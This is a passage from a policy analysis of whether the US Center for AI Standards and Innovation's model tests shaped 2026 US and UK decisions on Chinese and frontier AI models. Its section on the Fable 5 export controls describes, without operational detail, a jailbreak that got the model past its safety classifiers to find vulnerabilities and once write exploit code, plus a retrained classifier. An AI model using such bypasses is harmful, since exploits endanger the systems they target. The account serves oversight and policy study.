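The House investigation led to a more consequential use. The chairmen opened it in April 2026, citing the growing adoption of Chinese models and "unauthorized model distillation", the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs without permission (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation had measured adoption, but its key findings did not include distillation.

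By November the chairmen had added a warning about cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. They very probably meant GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. They cited the finding to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

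The committees put other evidence first, a report from an American AI developer that the same model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. They also had company documents, classified briefings and a September advisory from three security agencies. They could have made their main proposal, a national effort to build American open-weight models, without CAISI, because it addresses a commercial problem. American developers had not matched the price, performance and flexibility of Chinese models.

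Neither Budd's letter nor the House report is a government decision, so neither gets the verdict "used". The House report comes closer because Congress could turn its recommendations into law. A later bill that cited the NIST finding as a reason for a restriction would get the verdict "used".

### The purchasing agreement

A government buyer could act on a test more directly than a committee could, by choosing or rejecting a model. On 18 March 2026 CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced an agreement on evaluating AI for USAi, the federal AI platform.

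CAISI's role in the agreement is mainly to advise. According to GSA, CAISI is to supply tools and guidance that help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal work. CAISI and GSA are also to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists tools for measuring how well a system performs after an agency adopts it. GSA contributes the platform and its reach across government. GSA did not promise in either announcement to buy a model that does well or to exclude one that does badly, and neither announcement mentions Chinese models.

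GSA was already evaluating models. It launched USAi with its own "AI Evaluation Suite" and promoted the platform as a way for employees to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions" (GSA). The agreement could improve these tests, but GSA would have run some without it. The White House had also assigned GSA to build a procurement toolbox, in a part of the Action Plan that does not mention CAISI.

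FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a GSA spokesman did not answer questions about current evaluation practice, the scoring or whether results would be public. It also described a separate draft contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Such a clause could make test results commercially important, but GSA did not connect it with CAISI in the announcement.

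The only AI company whose exclusion FedScoop mentioned was Anthropic, which the government had banned after a clash with the Pentagon, apparently over whether the government could use its technology for "any lawful Government purpose". That dispute was about contract terms, so a test score would not have settled it.

No purchase or exclusion can be traced to a CAISI test. The Wilson Center similarly wrote in August that the public record "does not yet show how agencies use the findings" in purchasing or other decisions. It suggested that uncertainty in the industry about what benchmarks are good for could explain this. Poor records are another possible reason, because if an agency doesn't record why it chose a model, there will be no trace of a test even if the test decided the choice. The same audit cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that GSA and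 three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

The verdict for the agreement is "named" because the agreement gives CAISI a role. The verdict for purchases is "no trace found", but a GSA evaluation record showing that officials dropped a model after a poor result would change it.

### Testing in support of a settled policy

The White House ordered the evaluations of Chinese models as part of a plan to win a race against China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then presented the first results as showing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A sceptic could object that officials had already settled the policy and wanted the tests to justify it, in which case the findings would not have influenced their decision.

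Politicians' use of the results supports this objection. In September 2025 Lutnick argued that Americans should avoid DeepSeek because it was "trailing far behind". In November 2026 the House chairmen argued that Americans should be wary of Chinese models partly because one had become so capable. Both can be right, since a weak model can endanger its users and a strong one can help attackers. But if officials would discourage Chinese AI whatever its scores, the scores don't decide the policy. The committees also warned that the behaviour of Chinese models may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect", so even an excellent result might not show that a model is safe.

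The objection is weaker against CAISI's staff, who published several results that did not suit Lutnick's message. They reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 had better defences than its Chinese rivals. Staff who aimed only to support his message would probably have left these results out.

Tests can still change how officials apply a policy they have already chosen. The hijacking results matter most for agents that can read email or use passwords, and much less for a model that only summarises documents. A federal agency could use these results to ban Chinese models as agents but allow them to summarise documents. Companies already draw similar distinctions. Airbnb runs customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data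 to China. The remaining risks come from how the model behaves, and CAISI's tests measure some of them.

No public rule or purchasing decision yet cites CAISI to draw such a line. The verdict for the policy of discouraging Chinese AI is "named", because the White House wrote CAISI's tests into the plan before it had any results to use. The September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is the first place to look for evidence of a stronger verdict. Two of those three agencies sit on CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, so they could get its findings directly. Unlike a senator or a committee, they also advise organisations on what to do.

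## US decisions on frontier models in 2026

Most of CAISI's published tests cover Chinese models, but the US government's largest AI decisions of 2026 were about American ones. Between June and August, the White House created a process for reviewing frontier models before release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the government delayed an OpenAI model. Commerce describes CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing, so if CAISI's tests shape any US decisions, they should have shaped these.

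| Date in 2026 | Event | Verdict on CAISI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the top job at CAISI after four days | No verdict, as the decision was about CAISI |
| 5 May | Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No verdict, as CAISI does the testing |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | No trace found |
| By 10 June | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | No verdict, as the decision was about CAISI |
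| 12 June | Commerce puts export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Named |
| 26 and 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls in two steps | Named, and close to "used" |
| June to July | The government delays, then approves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | No trace found |
| By 3 August | The administration finalises its review framework | Not testable while the text is secret |

### A new director and three agreements

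Accounts differ on who removed Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's account explains the sudden reversal better, because Commerce presumably knew about Burns's career when it chose him. Neither account links the change to anything CAISI had found.

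On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had been ordered to take it down while the White House worked out its executive order on AI.

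That explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it fits the dates. If it is right, the White House did not want CAISI's agreements to come before a policy it was still negotiating.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump postponed the order in May after objections from people who thought it conceded too much to AI "doomers". CAISI's place in the policy was already in doubt. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that a tech industry source asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws in AI models, when NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) usually led such work.

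The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the Treasury in the lead. In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a review process. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" (NIST). This is the order's only mention of Commerce or NIST. As Axios reported, the order does not mention CAISI.

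The three bodies had to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. Some news reports described this as 30 days before public release, which could be considerably later.

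Commerce has less say over the threshold, which largely determines which models the process covers, than over the rest of the process. Trump left the threshold to the NSA's director, who must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The commerce secretary and NIST's director are not on that list. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore has a right to comment on how the process works but no guaranteed say in the threshold. The order also tells the three lead bodies to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they could still bring CAISI in.

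Biden's 2024 memorandum put the institute in charge of unclassified cyber testing. Trump's order covers much of the same work, but the measurements are classified. That is a reason to give the work to the NSA regardless of how well CAISI is regarded. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about it.

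Reporters have traced several of the order's terms to particular people. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause ruling out any mandatory licence. These arguments were about the burden on industry, so a test result could not have settled them.

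The verdict is "no trace found", although two signs suggest that CAISI contributed something. First, Lawfare argued that the order would largely have extended CAISI's existing testing agreements and added a layer of coordination. But governments had been seeking voluntary access to unreleased models since 2023, so the idea may not have come from CAISI. Second, Anthropic listed CAISI among the offices it had dealt with while the government developed the approach behind the order. CAISI was therefore probably present for some of the discussions, but Anthropic did not describe what CAISI's staff contributed.

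Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. In it, he told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce is not listed for that work, even though the 2025 Action Plan gave CAISI a shared role in helping developers protect their AI.

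### The instruction to stop publishing

In the week after the order, newspapers reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed this to several people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Both articles may rest on the same original report. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed its protest letter to Cairncross, among others.

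*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026), an Associated Press article from November, says that the center, CAISI, "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because CAISI completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and later published results on Kimi K3. The halt either did not cover Chinese models or did not last for them. Burke also wrote that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing. This narrower statement fits NIST's news list better.

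The halt also makes CAISI's influence harder to judge. Officials can't cite reports that CAISI hasn't published, so the lack of citations after early June is weaker evidence against influence than it would have been in May.

### Why Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

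The method surprised some members of Congress. House members told Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) that it appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities". In August, senators complained in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that Commerce had used a rarely invoked power and cited an undisclosed concern.

The one reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter contained no specific details and that the company understood the real trigger to be a jailbreak.

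Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a vulnerability. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would have more use for a public model if it could get past the safeguards.

The finding that started the dispute therefore came from Amazon, not CAISI. As far as the reporting shows, Amazon did not raise its concerns through CAISI either. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) identified Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the point of contact when the company raised them. CAISI is officially industry's main contact for testing. If it also filled that role in practice, a company that had broken a rival's safeguards would probably have gone there first.

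The best evidence that CAISI mattered comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared statement for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July, covered his bureau's funding, but members also asked him about Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation" of the risks of spreading the model.

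A member then asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that the assessment function sat elsewhere in Commerce, and cited CAISI.

This official account, given to Congress by someone closely involved, connects the controls with CAISI more directly than anything else on the public record. But Kessler was describing which office does assessments. In the exchange as reported, he did not say whether CAISI had assessed these models before 12 June, what it had found or whether Lutnick had read the results. He also needed to show that there was a technical basis for the controls, and CAISI was the obvious office to cite whether or not its tests had influenced the decision.

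CAISI may well have had results before Lutnick imposed the controls. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers had reached that view of the original safeguards by 12 June, Lutnick imposed the controls despite their advice, at least about the safeguards. But Anthropic did not date the tests, and it had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable result. CAISI could also have found the safeguards strong but the model dangerous enough to control anyway.

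Other agencies had little opportunity to add evidence. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said that such letters do not require the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

The verdict for the controls is "named" because Kessler said CAISI had a role in the government's assessments but didn't identify a finding that Lutnick had used.

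### How the controls came off

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He credited the Bureau of Industry and Security's own evaluation, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and did not mention CAISI.

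That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer two weeks later. If assessment is CAISI's job, BIS either relied on CAISI's results for its evaluation or assessed something else. BIS may have looked at who could get access to the models while CAISI looked at what the models could do. That would make both officials right, but neither described such a division of work.

The main technical change between the two dates was to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and sets them to block many harmless requests too as a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. The company found in tests that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks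 the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often.

CAISI tested this new version. Lutnick's approval depended on the safeguards being adequate, and neither side has described any other government test of them, so CAISI's result very probably reached the people deciding. Of the year's decisions on American models, this is the strongest case for CAISI's influence.

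Other causes could have produced the same outcome. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described intense daily talks. According to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to reopen access. Lutnick also discussed wider access to advanced models in meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit that month. Fox Business noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

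The verdict is "named" because Anthropic says CAISI took part in the review, but Lutnick's statements don't cite CAISI's findings. A CAISI test report dated before 30 June and sent to Lutnick or Kessler would raise the verdict to "used".

Even a clear result from CAISI would have been hard to turn into a decision, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. CAISI's listed tasks include helping industry write voluntary standards, but Anthropic presented the scale as a project among companies.

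### GPT-5.6

Semafor reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had delayed the model and then approved it, with CAISI "only peripherally involved".

This case has left less of a record than the Anthropic one. There was no public letter like Lutnick's, and S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no question to Kessler about the model. The model's safety document does not mention CAISI, which is modest evidence that CAISI's tests contributed little, though CAISI may have reported its findings only to officials.

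The verdict is "no trace found", but with so few documents to search, this says little about what happened.

### Was CAISI sidelined?

The two main descriptions of CAISI's role both appear in Transformer's July article, which says that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI and that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for AI models. The other accounts come from people who have direct knowledge but also strong interests.

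| Account | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Others made the decisions, and CAISI's tests seemed to have little influence | Transformer | Politico's list of officials in the discussions, and the article's own judgement |
| CAISI's head held technical meetings | Axios; Transformer | News reports, with no account of what he advised |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Anthropic | The company's own dealings with CAISI |
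| Assessing models is CAISI's job within Commerce | Kessler, reported by S&P Global | Testimony from an official defending the controls |
| CAISI will have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards | Transformer | An earlier report that the article does not identify |

The "sidelined" account has the most detail about who was involved. Politico's list of officials who weighed in at the start included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall's meetings with Anthropic and other officials began the following Monday, apparently 15 June, three days after the controls. According to Transformer, Fall had also received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, which is different from briefing the people who made the decision.

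The article has weaker evidence about the effect of the tests. Its two sources familiar with CAISI's role confirmed that testing continued, but the article does not attribute to them its conclusion that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence". It also does not discuss Kessler's testimony. The article argues for giving CAISI more money and authority, and that case is stronger if officials ignore the agency than if they quietly rely on it.

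NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* likewise described CAISI as "on the sidelines" of some of the biggest decisions. It mentioned Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Commerce was among the departments named in the programme, so CAISI could take part through its parent department, much as it could under the executive order.

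The accounts conflict less than they appear to. All the dated evidence is consistent with CAISI testing the models competently and passing on the results while a handful of senior people decided what to do, partly for other reasons. If so, "sidelined" is fair for the decision to impose the controls, since no one has shown that CAISI's view affected it, but the word is probably too strong for the decision to lift them.

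The word "crucial" was a forecast about the framework, and so far nobody outside the process has been able to check it.

### The unpublished framework

The administration met its deadline or came close. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of the framework's contents. The text was still not public on 10 September, according to Watson's CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

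Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents.

The missing text matters because the executive order leaves practical details undecided. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. The order also leaves the threshold to be set later. In August, officials could have given CAISI most of the testing or none of it.

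There are practical reasons to expect that the three lead bodies gave CAISI some role. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, described CISA, one of the three, as "in tatters", with a third of its staff gone and nearly all its senior career officials forced out. CAISI already has specialists who test frontier models, agreements with the companies, and a taskforce that includes the NSA. An under-staffed agency with 60 days to build a testing process would have good reason to use those resources. A large role for CAISI is therefore plausible, but none of this shows that it had one.

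Although the framework is voluntary, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path set out in the order. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also presented the June controls as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing models. If CAISI supplies the measurements for such standards, its tests could affect every large release. The framework would show whether CAISI has that role, so the verdict for now is "not testable".

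### The White House takes a closer hold

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also act as head of CAISI. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. The center still had no permanent head in November.

Meanwhile the White House was creating new structures for AI policy. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force had no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and Raman was not one of its four leaders.

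A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost his job. So by the time of the June decisions, Cairncross may have been both helping to manage CAISI and telling it not to publish.

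Two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account in November, saying that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told Burke that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, because staff who work beside the president's advisers are more likely to be heard but less free to publish results those advisers dislike.

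The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions about the center. Its statement was about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from a different group of advisers.

CAISI has continued its technical work. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed through a partnership with the center to help federal agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it the first from that partnership. Agencies could use it in later decisions about models.

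### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to give CAISI a basis in law. Neither of the two proposals that have received most of the attention had passed by July, when the last detailed accounts of them appeared.

The AI Security and Innovation Act had got further. The House Science Committee considered and amended it in the last week of June. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its present role into law. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether to move it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. Two people familiar with the committee's talks told Transformer that some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments instead. One argument for a move is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning that a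 profitable product is dangerous.

The Great American AI Act is more ambitious. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who drafted it with the Democrat Lori Trahan, said at a hearing that it would "formalize" CAISI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The draft would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

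Most Democrats would not accept another provision in the draft, which would override state AI laws. Transformer judged that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as a discussion draft on 9 July. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be introduced again.

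The smaller bill would protect CAISI's existence but would not change who acts on its advice. Lutnick could have imposed and lifted the June controls in the same way if that bill had been law. The larger bill would let CAISI decide who may audit a frontier model, so developers would have to deal with it even if the White House had no interest in its tests.

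## Influence that leaves no public document

When the verdict is "no trace found", an institute can point out that it gives most of its advice in private. Its staff brief ministers, call officials and attend classified meetings, and none of this has to appear in a law or strategy.

Advice can influence a decision without leaving a public document. It is most useful early, while officials are still choosing between options and have not yet written anything that could cite it. It can also stop a policy before it is announced. For example, a minister might drop a plan for emergency rules after testers report that a model can't do what newspapers claim, and no public document would record the decision. Secrecy also has practical uses. Developers share unreleased models in confidence, and publishing a weakness can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. Ministers might also stop asking for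 briefings if they expected to see them in the press.

In at least one clear British case, unpublished results reached ministers. Kendall and Jarvis used an internal UK AISI estimate of AI progress in their April 2026 letter to businesses, a month before the institute published the figure. If they had left it out, it would have looked as if nobody in government had read the estimate.

The lack of a public record could mean that ministers took an institute's advice privately or that they ignored it. Confidentiality can explain why a plan for handling cyberattacks cites nobody, but it is a poor explanation for the missing citation in the government's labour-market assessment, which dealt with nothing secret.

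A checker can still partly test the defence. If it is right, private papers that come to light should contain advice relevant to a decision, and the people who received the advice should be able to say what it changed.

### The letter to the prime minister

One such paper became public in November 2026, when Andy Burnham had the institute publish its letter to him. De Zoete and Burnikell dated the four-page letter Sunday 29 November, and Downing Street released it the following afternoon. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They said this had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to extracts in The Straits Times. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

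On the day of publication, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office listed the principles as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham cited the directors' conclusion when he argued for such an agreement, so the verdict for that proposal is "used".

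The dates make a stronger verdict hard to justify. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, and his office credited conversations with AI companies as well as with the institute. A prime minister is unlikely to set up a Cabinet committee overnight. The institute may have given him the same advice weeks earlier, but others may have too. The quoted passages contain general judgements and no test results, so they don't help tell these sources apart.

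The letter may also be unusual. The prime minister published it within a day, so he probably wanted it for public use, and the directors may have written it with that in mind. It proves that they can reach him, but it is weak evidence of what they usually tell him or how often he listens.

### The exercises and briefings of 2025

Beaumont wrote that the institute had run "multiple exercises and briefings" in 2025 with national security partners and across government, to help teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He gave no dates, numbers, scenarios or list of departments, and he named no decision, so the verdict on the claim as written is "not testable". A checker could test a claim that a department changed its plan for an AI emergency after taking part, by comparing the plan before and after the exercise.

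Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, said that training he had developed there with a colleague had reached over 400 civil servants (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). The figure is a useful measure of reach, but it doesn't show what any of them did differently.

The institute has been more open about exercises abroad. With the research organisation RAND Europe and the Canadian institute Mila, it helped to develop three for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members during an invented crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally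 capable rival model appeared that had few safeguards and was free for anyone to download, so the government could no longer contain the problem by putting pressure on one developer.

The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's account. They concluded that governments needed agreed thresholds for escalation, reviews of how exposed their systems were, and their own technical capacity to evaluate AI. RAND published these findings, though some are unflattering.

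The British exercises may have produced similar lessons. If so, a British emergency plan written after 2025 might contain thresholds that earlier versions lacked. Those thresholds would be only weak evidence of influence, since emergency planners also use thresholds for floods and epidemics, but they would be more evidence than Beaumont offered.

### What disclosure laws can reach

Anyone can ask a British department for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the United States passed a similar law in 1966. Both laws let the government withhold the kinds of records that would best show an institute's influence.

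| What the government can protect | UK law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Security information | Section 23 (security bodies) and section 24 (national security) | Exemption 1 (classified records) and Exemption 3 (records that another law keeps secret) |
| Advice before a decision | Section 35 (forming policy) and section 36 (frank advice) | Exemption 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Companies' confidential information | Sections 41 and 43 | Exemption 4 |

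In Britain, a department that wants to withhold advice under section 35 has to weigh the public interest in releasing it, and the case for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have made the decision. Section 24 requires the same balancing, but section 23 mostly doesn't. Section 23 covers information that came from or relates to MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and similar bodies, and a department can refuse to confirm that it holds any. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so section 23 would cover much of its joint work with the institute.

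A request for the scenario of an exercise with MI5 would therefore almost certainly fail, but a request for the number and months of exercises in 2025, the civilian departments that attended and any contractors' fees would have a reasonable chance. A narrow request is safer, because a central government department can refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time.

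A request for "all briefings" from the institute could be refused as too burdensome. In March 2025 somebody made an unrelated request to the technology department for the prompts that four ministers had given to ChatGPT and similar systems, along with the answers. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused under section 14, which covers requests that are too burdensome as well as vexatious ones.

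It may also be less clear now where to send a request. Burnham scrapped DSIT when he reorganised the government in July 2026, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute's website still named DSIT as its parent department on 30 November.

The best American test so far is the lawsuit over the White House's secret framework for reviewing frontier models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on 7 August 2026, then sued. In September the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government withheld the remaining 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages.

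The government had to give the group an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, one day before the president's deadline, and a draft executive order from 24 May. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to withhold the framework. Even a complete refusal can therefore establish that a document existed on a certain date, which a checker needs to work out the order of events.

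The lawsuit was not designed to produce evidence about CAISI's advice and has not produced any. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security as defendants, but not NIST or CAISI. By September the group had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the "trusted partners", the terms for companies joining the Gold Eagle programme, and the legal authority for both schemes. Technical advice from CAISI would fall outside most of that request.

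A better request would ask NIST only for the dates on which CAISI sent assessments of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to other officials in June 2026. Exemption 5 protects opinions and recommendations more strongly than plain facts, so NIST might release the dates even if it withheld the assessments. The dates would show whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have seen CAISI's results before he imposed the export controls.

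Official inquiries can get more information than people who file requests. But the committee of MPs that reported in November 2026 focused on the institute's powers and its access to models, not on whether private briefings had changed a policy. Concluding that no British audit or request has produced evidence of such a change would require searching the department's published responses and the reports of the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament.

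### People who hold both jobs

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Burnham created the Taskforce in July 2026, with the science minister Lord Vallance as its chair (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

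She is one of several links between the institute and the centre of government. Ollie Ilott, who directed the institute in 2024, now leads the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer before becoming the institute's interim director, a post he has since left. In May 2024 the institute listed GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and the deputy national security adviser, Matt Collins, on its advisory board.

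These links make influence likely. An adviser who helps run the tests knows which results matter, can explain them without waiting for publication, and already has the prime minister's trust. Ilott knows whom to call when the Taskforce has a technical question.

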